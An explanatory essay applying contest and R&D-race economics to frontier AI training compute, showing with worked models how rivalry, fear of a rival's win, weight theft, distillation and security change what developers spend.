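# How competition and secrecy affect incentives to scale frontier AI training compute

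## What a frontier training run costs and how it can be copied

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at a given time. A handful of American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI) compete to build them, and several Chinese firms are some months behind. The work requires a lot of computing, and a leading developer now spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing. How much a company is willing to spend depends partly on what its competitors do and partly on how soon those competitors can get the same result without paying for it. Governments, especially those of the US and China, weigh similar factors when deciding how hard to push their own developers.

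Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note on Anthropic's figures that Willison (2025) posted. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it learns to solve science problems and write code, among other things, according to Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

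### What a rival can copy

A training run produces a file containing the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. A thief who copied the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, would have the model without having paid for its training.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall the weights once they are public. One such open-weight model is GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Researchers at Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, ran it in an offline sandbox, where it built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

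Developers guard the knowledge of how they trained a model separately from its weights, which do not reveal it. This knowledge is made up of algorithmic secrets: training methods, recipes for preparing data, and the results of experiments, including failed ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an unusually clear example of this secrecy. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence behind them, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

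In distillation, a developer sends large numbers of questions to another company's model and trains its own model on the answers to try to reproduce some of the other model's abilities. This doesn't require the other model's weights or training methods. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of doing this to Claude through more than 13 million exchanges (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

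### Three bills for computing

People often conflate three expenses when they discuss what a model "cost to train". The final training run produces the model the public uses. Before that run, developers use research computing for experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, failed attempts, and models that are never released. Inference is the computing a finished model needs to answer its users.

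Final training runs account for a small share of spending on R&D computing. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of it went on the final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. At first, such an estimate existed only for OpenAI. In January 2026, MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong, and their listing documents disclosed what each had spent on R&D computing. Denain and Wu used these figures to make the same estimate for both companies.

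| Company | Spending period | R&D computing | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, the R&D totals come from the filings, while Denain and Wu had to build up the cost of the final runs from the training compute of each model:

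cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. The pretraining estimate assumes utilization of 15% to 35% and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. On those assumptions, a 10²⁶ FLOP pretraining run would cost about $120 million to $560 million.

The estimates have other limitations. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost $5 million or $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers fees for rented computing but leaves out the machines it owns. All the percentages measure spending, not operations performed. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a big run does, so the final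 run's share of operations is probably higher than its share of spending. Still, a company spending $5 billion and two spending under $250 million, on different continents, all put most of their R&D computing into something other than the models they released.

If most of the expense lies in finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can avoid most of it. Economists use the term "spillover" for a benefit that one party's research gives to others who did not pay for it. With such spillovers, companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments and so devote a larger share of their spending to final runs. In the table, MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from the three data points, which seem too few to support one.

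The share of compute used for inference varies by company and by year. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, after using more than half for R&D in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its IPO filing. Although its revenue was growing very fast, most of that spending went to R&D and less than a third, by the company's estimate, went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

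### How fast the bill is growing

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). That is a doubling every 5.2 months, and growth of roughly 10,000-fold over the whole period. Training costs have grown more slowly, about 3.5-fold a year. Better chips account for most of the difference. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, and 3.5 times 1.49 is a little over five.

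Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing, which has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Developers have done this by using a larger share of the supply, and they had room to do so. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five American companies together probably used less than half of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers and uses such as recommendation systems.

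Epoch AI measures a company's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it on paper. For December 2025, its median estimates were 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide enough (1.0 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind) that the order at the top is uncertain, but capacity is clearly growing. OpenAI's had grown about 17-fold in two years, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023.

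The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs may well exist. Most American developers no longer publish their training compute, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed models after early 2025, so the fivefold trend is a less reliable guide to 2026 than its precision suggests.

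### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

In December 2026 one of those developers, Anthropic, supplied some of the missing information. Its co-founder and chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered the statement in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The count includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Grok 4, an older and weaker model, took at least five times as much compute as these Claude models.

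According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. That would complicate regulation, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for a frontier model. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP.

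McCandlish's statement does not show that scaling has stopped. McCandlish wrote "most," and the exceptions may be the most important models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute without contradicting the statement. He guesses that the company's next big run, which it has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP, which would be three times as much as Grok 4's.

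The statement also concerns single runs, while most of the spending goes to other work. Total computing kept growing even as many individual runs stayed modest. Even under Denain and Wu's high-cost assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about 6% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still regards computing as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

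When a final training run needs less hardware, hardware is less of a barrier to followers. Knowing how to get so much from 10²⁶ FLOP then becomes a larger part of the leader's advantage, and relatively more valuable for a rival to take.

### Where the chips are

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, as Bogaart and colleagues report from Epoch AI's data on chip imports. The gap is widening, and *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) puts the American share for the first half of 2026 at 78%. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but it relies more on weaker chips, partly because American export controls keep the best ones out. Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records, which it could use because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. These records show which country a chip went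 to but not who rents it, and OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, own very little of the hardware they use.

Individual sites show a similar imbalance. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Huawei's center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of that, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If Huawei's chips reached the utilization Denain and Wu assume for Nvidia's, Horinger could still finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in one to two and a half months. The chip shortage therefore probably limits China's ability to train any one model less than it limits how many experiments its developers can run first and how many users they can serve afterwards.

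### Two senses of secrecy

"Secrecy" can mean keeping a model from being copied. A developer secures its weights, does not publish its methods and tries to detect customers who are distilling its models. These measures protect what economists call appropriability, the share of an innovation's value that whoever paid for it can keep.

Secrecy can also mean hiding how far a company has got, which affects what rivals believe even if it doesn't affect what they can build. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens inside AI companies, and proposes that the companies publish, among other things, how they allocate their computing. In December 2026, Kaplan released Anthropic's record of pretraining results, a kind of data he notes companies rarely share. It included three internal models that the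 public had never seen, the oldest dating from August.

A company can guard against copying without hiding its progress. METR's report, for example, revealed something about the pace of research at Anthropic while the methods stayed redacted. An open-weight developer does nearly the reverse when it releases a finished model without disclosing what it is training now. Keeping a new model in-house does both, because rivals cannot distill a model they cannot query and may not know that it exists.

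## How a rival raises what a developer will spend

Suppose two developers are trying to build the same new model, and whoever finishes first will take most of the customers. Developer 1 spends x₁ and developer 2 spends x₂. A simple way to describe the race is to let developer 1 finish first with probability

x₁ / (x₁ + x₂ + k)

and developer 2 with probability x₂ / (x₁ + x₂ + k). The constant k allows for both of them failing. It works like a third contestant that always spends k and whose victory leaves everyone without the model. The winner gets a prize worth V. The loser suffers a loss of L, perhaps because its existing customers leave or, if the developers belong to rival states, because the other side gains a military advantage. If both fail, they get nothing and have still spent their money.

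Economists call this kind of game a contest. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use a version that goes back to Tullock (1980) to study AI firms that also face a shared risk of disaster. Without that risk, the model takes only a few lines of algebra. Writing S for x₁ + x₂ + k, developer 1 expects to end up with

V·x₁/S − L·x₂/S − x₁

An extra dollar raises developer 1's chance of winning by (x₂ + k)/S² and lowers its rival's chance by x₂/S². It pays to keep spending until the last dollar brings in exactly a dollar, which gives the first-order condition

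[V·(x₂ + k) + L·x₂] / S² = 1

or, after rearranging,

V·k + (V + L)·x₂ = S²

V + L is the stake, the difference between what a developer gets by winning and by losing. The stake has more weight in this equation when the rival spends more. The other term, V·k, is the incentive a developer would have with no rival.

Because the two developers are alike, each spends the same amount x in equilibrium. Substituting x for both x₁ and x₂ gives V·k + (V + L)·x = (2x + k)², and solving for x gives

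x = [V + L − 4k + √((V + L − 4k)² + 16k(V − k))] / 8

### What fear adds to the prize

Take V = 100 and k = 10. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of anything in the AI industry.

If a developer that fails to win loses only the money it spent (L = 0), each developer spends about 24.3, for a total of 48.5. A single owner of both projects would spend only 21.6 in total. The extra 27 raises the chance that somebody succeeds from 68% to 83%. That improvement is worth only about 14.5, and the rest of the extra spending goes into the two developers' attempts to take the prize from each other.

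Now let L = 60, so that a rival's victory does real damage. Each developer spends about 36.2 and expects to lose 18.6. Neither can do better by stopping alone, because its rival would then have a 78% chance of winning and its own expected loss would be 47. Even if the rival cut its spending to 21.6, the best amount for an unopposed developer, the one that stopped would still expect to lose 41. If both stopped, each would break even. If they instead chose their spending to maximize their combined payoff, they would spend a total of 10, compared with 72.4 in the race.

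Fear of a rival's victory therefore raises spending much as a larger prize does. A feared loss of 60 brings each developer's spending to 36.2, while adding 60 to the prize, with no loss for the loser, would bring it to 39.5. But fear raises a developer's spending only if it expects its rival to spend too. In the first-order condition, L multiplies x₂, so a developer that believes its rival is spending nothing will spend 21.6 no matter how large the loss would be.

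Fear also makes developers harder to drive out. A developer gives up once its rival spends 90 or more when L = 0, but only once the rival spends about 146 when L = 60.

*Strategic R&D Policy* (Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph, 1989) draws a similar distinction between a "profit incentive" and a "competitive threat," and applies it to countries as well as firms. The distinction matters for policy because smaller expected profits would do little to restrain a developer that is spending mainly to keep someone else from winning.

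### More competitors

In the formula above, adding developers lowers what each one spends but raises the total. With five developers and L = 0, each spends 14.5, down from 24.3, but together they spend 72.4. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) reaches the same result in a classic model of a research race. Each of several identical firms pays a lump sum at the start and finishes at a random date. A larger sum makes an early finish more likely, with diminishing returns beyond some point, and the firm that finishes first takes the whole prize.

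If a firm's rate of success is proportional to its spending, Loury's payoff is the contest formula with L = 0 and the discount rate in place of k. Impatience and the chance of failure have the same effect in the formula because both reduce the value of a prize that may take a long time to arrive. In Loury's model, adding firms brings the first success sooner even though each firm invests less. In the example, going from two developers to five would bring it roughly a third sooner. Each firm still invests more than would be best for the group, because it ignores how its own effort lowers everyone else's chances.

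The result that each firm invests less depends on when firms pay. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, kept Loury's setup but had firms pay a running cost x until somebody succeeds, on top of a fixed cost F at the start. A firm's expected profit is then

[V·h(x) − x] / (a + h(x) + r) − F

where h(x) is the firm's own rate of success, a is its rivals' combined rate and r is the discount rate. In this version, more rivals make each firm spend more. A firm that fails to win today can try again tomorrow, so part of what it gains from winning today it might have gained later anyway. Stronger rivals make it less likely that there will be a tomorrow, which makes success today more urgent.

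AI developers fall somewhere between the two models. A company that builds its own data center pays much of the cost up front, as in Loury's model. One that rents chips can stop paying when the race is over, as in Lee and Wilde's, unless it has signed a multi-year contract. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so Lee and Wilde's model is somewhat more plausible for them. But theory alone is not enough to determine whether a sixth frontier developer would make the other five spend more or less.

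Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) examined a case without luck. Their model resembles an auction in which firms bid dates of invention, according to notes on a survey by Reinganum (1989), *The Timing Of Innovation Research Development And Diffusion*. Spending more buys an earlier date for certain, and coming second is worth nothing. In this model, a very small advantage can let one firm keep everyone else out, because a rival that knows it will be outbid has no reason to bid. Frontier training is less predictable because developers often cannot tell in advance which experiments will work.

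*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) models a race in which firms can change their spending along the way. Each firm accumulates knowledge, the cost of learning rises with the square of its pace, and all firms give up at a known final date if none has succeeded. If the first to succeed keeps the entire reward, firms work faster as time passes, and each works harder when it has more rivals. A larger reward for imitators lowers effort, and extra rivals may then reduce each firm's effort too. In the contest model's terms, the imitator's reward is a consolation prize that shrinks the stake. Firms still make some effort because a rival they wait to copy may never succeed.

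### Getting ahead

In the models of Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Reinganum, a firm's past research has no effect on its chance of success today. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) points out that no firm can then pull ahead, so the game is hardly a race. AI developers, however, do build on their past work, because they keep the results of old experiments and use existing models to help build new ones.

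When experience matters, a lead can end the competition. Fudenberg and colleagues considered two firms whose chance of discovery grows with the time they have spent on research. They assumed that the research would be profitable for one firm but not for two, and that a firm could not speed up to overtake its rival. If both firms keep going, the one that started first will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable whatever its rival does. The follower would then lose money by continuing, so it would have to quit. Because the follower can foresee this, it quits at the start, even if it is only a day behind.

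The result fails if the follower can jump ahead. In a version with two research stages, a firm that is behind may still be the first to complete the preliminary discovery, so it may keep competing for a while, or even to the end. The same can happen when each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay.

AI development looks more like the two-stage version, because a new training method can be worth more than months of accumulated experience. Even a follower that could not overtake might not quit. In these patent races, a firm that quits stops spending and loses nothing further, but in the example with L = 60, both developers continue at an expected loss because they would lose more by leaving. A government that regards a foreign lead as dangerous is in the same position as those developers.

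In most later models, a firm that falls behind keeps competing, at least for a while, but the two firms do not work equally hard. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, studied a two-stage race between two firms in which luck plays a part. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder if the follower catches up. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in a race with many steps, with both firms' efforts rising as the gap closes. The intuition is that another success takes the leader further from an expensive fight between equals, while a success by the follower brings that fight closer.

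Laboratory experiments support part of this theory. In *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, a test of Harris and Vickers's model, leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Kassab and Xie (2025) got results closer to the theory, with subjects trying hardest when tied and leaders trying harder than followers. Both experiments had people play simplified games, so neither is strong evidence about companies spending billions of dollars.

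In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000) explain why closeness between rivals matters even when there is no final prize. In their model, two firms in an industry innovate repeatedly, and each innovation lowers the innovator's costs. A firm that is behind must draw level before it can take the lead. A firm's incentive to do research is the difference between its profit if it innovates and its profit if it doesn't.

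Suppose an innovation cuts costs by about 12%. If the two firms' products are perfect substitutes, tied firms make no profit because they undercut each other until price equals cost, while a firm one step ahead makes a profit of about 12% of the industry's revenue. If customers don't regard the products as substitutes, each firm's profit is half of the industry's revenue whatever its costs, so it has no reason to innovate. A price war can therefore reduce an industry's profits while increasing what a tied firm gains by getting ahead.

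Fierce competition can also discourage firms that are behind, because price competition would leave them little profit even if they caught up. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) looked for both effects in data on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. Innovation first rose with competition and then fell, and the curve was steeper in industries where firms were technologically close. The researchers used changes in competition caused by privatizations, antitrust rulings and the European single market, which makes it less likely that innovation was driving competition instead. They measured innovation by patents weighted by citations. R&D spending, the subject at issue here, followed the same curve, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

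The leading American developers, several of which have roughly comparable computing capacity, are close rivals by these standards, so the models predict that they will spend heavily. Chinese developers are some months behind and spend far less, which fits the pattern of a discouraged follower. It also fits a simpler explanation, that they have less money and limited access to chips. The spending figures aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

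### How well the model fits AI

The basic contest leaves out much about AI, and each omission affects how much developers spend. The comparison is simplest when k = 0, which means somebody always wins. Two equal developers then each spend a quarter of the stake, (V + L)/4. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with V = 100 and L = 60 throughout.

| Version of the race | Each developer spends | Total |
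|---|---|---|
| Two equal developers, one prize | 40 | 80 |
| Chances depend on the square root of spending | 20 | 40 |
| One developer gets four times as much from each dollar | 25.6 | 51.2 |
| Two firms in each of two countries | 26.3 | 105 |
| Two smaller prizes, with an advantage for the first winner | 44.8 | 89.6 |
| Fixed supply of chips | 40 | 80 |

Diminishing returns to compute push spending down. If a lab's chances depend on the square root of its spending, outspending a rival two to one gives it a much smaller edge. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, similarly assumes that quadrupling the computing used for research only doubles its pace. Computing capacity in Gan's model also doubles every six months, so a lab that holds back will have far more hardware for the later stages. Halving the share of computing that goes to research, from 50% to 25%,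 therefore delays the end of a period of rapid progress only from 18 months to 22.1. Still, a four-month delay may matter a lot if the rival is two months behind. The incentive to spend depends on how much an extra dollar changes the order of finish, which can be a lot in a close race even when the dollar adds little speed.

Gan concludes that the contest for the prize explains most of the racing. In his baseline, the labs' impatience and the share of risk they impose on others together supply less than a tenth of the incentive needed for the pace he assumes, and the contest supplies the rest. This conclusion depends on the assumed pace, because Gan sets the research share at 50% and then fits the strength of the contest so that three labs will choose that share. He therefore infers the importance of the prize from what the other two factors leave unexplained, rather than measuring it directly.

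**Repeated prizes** can raise or lower spending. AI developers release new models every few months, and no release so far has ended the competition. A prize that lasts only until the next release is worth less than a permanent one, and a loss is smaller if the developer can recover it in the next round. With k = 0, however, splitting one prize equally between two rounds doesn't change total spending, and each developer spends 20 per round.

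Spending does change if an advantage carries over from one round to the next. Suppose the winner of the first round gets four times as much from each dollar in the second, because it has better models to use in its research. The second round is then so uneven that each developer spends only 12.8 on it. But winning the first round now brings a head start as well as half the prize, which raises the stake in that round from 80 to 128, and each developer spends 32 on it. So developers should spend more in total, and spend it earlier, if today's models help to build tomorrow's and leads last from one release to the next.

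**Having several firms in each country** raises national spending but lowers each firm's. In the table, a firm gets the prize only if it wins, and it suffers the loss of 60 only if a foreign firm wins. Each country then spends 52.5 in total, up from 40 with one firm. American companies are racing each other as well as China, and much of their spending would continue if the Chinese companies vanished. A government that wants only to stay ahead of a foreign rival has less reason to pay for the domestic part of the race, which duplicates work to settle which of its own companies wins. Gan also finds that adding labs makes each one race harder if the total risk at a given pace stays the same. The effect isn't purely commercial, because it arises partly from each lab bearing a smaller share of the harm it causes.

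**A shared supply of chips** weakens the link between spending and computing. The basic model assumes that a developer can buy as much computing as it likes at a constant price. If the supply is fixed, two developers who both raise their bids end up with the same chips at higher prices. Raising L from 0 to 60 increases each developer's bill from 25 to 40, but all the extra money goes to the chip sellers and buys no more computing. Neither developer can safely bid less, because every chip it gives up goes to its rival.

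The supply of AI chips is growing, and the leading developers can still increase their share of it by outbidding other users. As that share rises, less is left to take from others, so more of any additional spending will go into higher prices until factories can meet demand.

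## How expected theft and copying change the value of a training run

In practice, the loser of the race may steal the new model's weights, distill the model, or find out how the winner trained it. Let s be the probability that the loser copies the winner's success. If it does, the two developers compete with the same product and each gets c, regardless of which one won the race. If it doesn't, the winner gets V and the loser suffers L, as in the race without copying.

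A win is now worth (1 − s)V + sc to developer 1 on average, and a win by developer 2 is worth sc − (1 − s)L to it. Its expected payoff is therefore

[(1 − s)V + sc]·x₁/S + [sc − (1 − s)L]·x₂/S − x₁

This has the same form as before, with (1 − s)V + sc in place of V and (1 − s)L − sc in place of L. The old first-order condition still applies after the substitution. When both developers spend x, it becomes

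[(1 − s)V + sc]·k + (1 − s)(V + L)·x = (2x + k)²

The stake falls from V + L to (1 − s)(V + L). The shared reward c does not affect the stake, because a developer whose rival can copy gets c whether it wins or loses. The other term, the incentive to spend without a rival, also falls if c is less than V.

Take V = 100, k = 10 and c = 40. With s = 0.5 and L = 0, the condition is 700 + 50x = (2x + 10)², which gives x = 13.6. The table shows total spending by both developers, next to what they would spend if they chose the amount jointly.

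| Chance of copying | Race, L = 0 | Joint choice, L = 0 | Race, L = 60 | Joint choice, L = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.5 | 21.6 | 72.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 27.1 | 20.0 | 36.5 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 18.3 | 10.0 | 18.3 |

If copying is certain, L makes no difference, because neither developer can end up without a model that the other has. Each developer then spends only to make the model exist, and would prefer the other to pay for it. The condition reduces to ck = S², which fixes total spending at 10 but not how the developers split it. Each developer ignores the 40 that its success would bring its rival, whereas a joint owner would count both shares and spend 18.3.

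The two developers spend more than is good for them jointly when secrecy is perfect, and less when theft is certain. They switch from overspending to underspending at about s = 0.71 when L = 0 and s = 0.83 when L = 60. Developers who fear each other also gain a lot from being copied. With L = 60, each expects to lose 18.6 when secrecy is perfect and to make 15 when theft is certain.

The value a model keeps for its owner once a rival has a copy, c, matters most when copying is likely. If a price war between identical models drives c below 10, no one in this example spends anything when copying is certain. If the model is just as useful to its owner after a rival gets it (c = 100), total spending is 21.6, the same as for a developer with no rival.

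The copier may also get less than the developer it copied. Suppose copying is certain but the winner keeps 60 and the copier gets 20. The shares still total 80, but total spending is 22.4 instead of 10 because winning is worth 40 more than losing. There are good reasons to expect a gap like this. Distillation passes on a model's answers but not its ability to recover from mistakes during long tasks, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). A thief with the weights gets the whole model but still has to pay to run it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training compute stays near GPT-4's level while the compute used to answer each question grows 100-fold. In that future, anyone using a stolen model on a large scale would spend far more on running it than the theft had saved on training.

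In this model, s is a belief, and developers have little evidence to base it on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. But it cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, so a developer could reasonably assume a high s without having seen a theft.

### When only one side can steal

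The usual worry in Washington is about theft in one direction, from American developers to China. Suppose developer 2 always copies developer 1's successes, while developer 1 can never copy developer 2's. If developer 1 wins, both get c. If developer 2 wins, it gets V and developer 1 suffers L. The first-order conditions are now different:

ck + (c + L)·x₂ = S² for developer 1

Vk + (V − c)·x₁ = S² for developer 2

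With L = 0, developer 1 spends 4.1, down from 24.3 without theft. Developer 2, the thief, hardly cuts back and spends 21.2, because it can still keep whatever it builds and developer 1 no longer builds much worth stealing. *One-Way Spillovers, Endogenous Innovator/Imitator Roles and Research Joint Ventures* (Amir and Wooders, 2000) studies a different one-way case, in which knowledge flows only from the firm that does more research to the one that does less. Two identical firms then end up in different roles, one as innovator and the other as imitator.

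With L = 60, the victim, developer 1, behaves quite differently. It spends 18.9, and developer 2 spends 17.3. Developer 1 will have to share any success, but sharing gives it 40 and losing gives it −60, so its stake is still 100. A government that fears a rival may therefore pay for a model it expects the rival to steal. Total spending is 36.2, well below the 72.4 of a race with no theft but more than three times the 10 spent if both developers could steal. An American developer's poor security reduces spending less if Chinese developers keep their own work secret.

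### The argument that security encourages racing

Several people have reached the same conclusion without the algebra. The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum is that if a rival can easily steal the winner's weights, the winner won't stay ahead for long, so winning is worth less. Losing is also less bad, because the loser will soon have the model too. Better security reverses both effects and so gives each side more reason to race.

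Peter Jordan's post *Hot Take* argues that each step toward better security makes investment and racing more attractive. At one extreme, if anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain profit or military advantage by training one, so advanced AI would get built only if some rich group paid for it as philanthropy. At the other, if nobody could steal a model, whoever built artificial general intelligence (AGI) first could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to invest would be enormous. The real world is somewhere in between. Jordan sets aside the misuse of stolen models and accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse.

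Jordan points out a problem with his own reasoning. He believes that state actors could almost certainly steal models from any of the three biggest labs, so several governments would steal an AGI as soon as a company had built it. That would probably wipe out the return on the investment, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit aim of building an AGI. He doesn't understand why investors would pay for something that others can take, or why anyone pays to develop open-weight models.

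The puzzle is weaker if copies arrive late or work less well, because a training run can then still bring some gain even if copying is certain. It is also weaker if investors think theft is unlikely, since they would then be mistaken in Jordan's view but not irrational.

*Lock Down the Labs*, from Situational Awareness, a series of essays on the race to superintelligence, shares Jordan's premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that trillions of dollars of American investment will be wasted if China can steal the weights or the key algorithmic secrets, so the labs must become far more secure. Both positions are consistent with the model. The essay assumes the investment will be made and considers who will benefit from it, whereas Jordan considers whether anyone would make it. Security is clearly worth having for a country determined to spend the money anyway, but it has a downside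 for someone who wants less money spent on the race.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if espionage works, an American project to build superintelligence would not get ahead, because its adversaries could keep pace. If espionage doesn't work, those adversaries might attack the project, a response that the contest leaves out. A secure project raises L for the other side, and a state facing a large enough L could attack instead of spending more on training.

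Other race models assume no copying. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players choose when to deploy AGI. If the system turns out to be safe, the leader receives a fraction 1 − S of its value and the follower receives S. S is expected to be close to zero in this model. That assumption is reasonable for a race between secure projects, but it would overstate the reward for winning if the follower could copy the system within weeks.

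Strict security also slows research, which works in the opposite direction. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, researchers under strict rules can't run some experiments, may not be allowed to use the newest models to speed up their work, and see fewer of their colleagues' results. Suppose that strict security reduces s from 0.5 to 0 but halves what each dollar of research achieves, which has the same effect in the contest as doubling k. With L = 0, total spending rises by two-thirds, from 27.1 to 45.3, but the chance that somebody succeeds falls from 73% to 69%, and success would come slightly later. This result depends on the assumed halving, and nobody has measured the real figure.

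### The economics of spillovers

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) argued that private companies will do too little research, partly because they can't keep what they learn to themselves. Without legal protection, an inventor who sells information to one buyer creates a competitor, because the buyer can reproduce it for almost nothing. Patents only partly solve this, because using information tends to reveal it and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are mainly useful for doing more research. Much of what an AI developer learns from its experiments is also mainly useful for further research.

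Arrow also saw an advantage in secrets leaking. Once information exists, it is efficient to let everyone use it for free, but then nobody has a reason to pay for producing it.

Spence (1984), in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*, added that spillovers weaken each firm's incentive to do research but also make research cheaper for the industry as a whole. Five firms that can't learn from each other must each do all of the research themselves, but if everything leaks, it only has to be done once. Total spending can therefore fall by more than progress does, because less of the remaining money goes into repeating work.

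To see when rivals do too much research and when they do too little, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, used a model of two firms selling the same product. The price is a − bQ, where Q is their total output. Research lowers costs, and a fraction β of each firm's research also benefits the other, so that firm i's cost per unit is

A − xᵢ − βxⱼ

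An amount x of research costs γx²/2. The firms choose their research first and their output afterwards. Working backwards, firm i will produce

qᵢ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

The last term shows how a rival's research affects firm i. That research makes the rival a tougher competitor, but it also lowers firm i's own costs. On balance, firm i loses when β is below one half and gains when β is above it.

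If each firm chooses research to maximize its own profit, both do

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If they choose research jointly but still compete for customers, each does

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The two amounts are equal at β = 0.5. The table below shows how much research each firm does when a − A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 3. The last column is the best amount if customers' gains count as well as the firms' profits.

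| Spillover β | Firms choose separately | Firms choose jointly | Customers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 40.0 |
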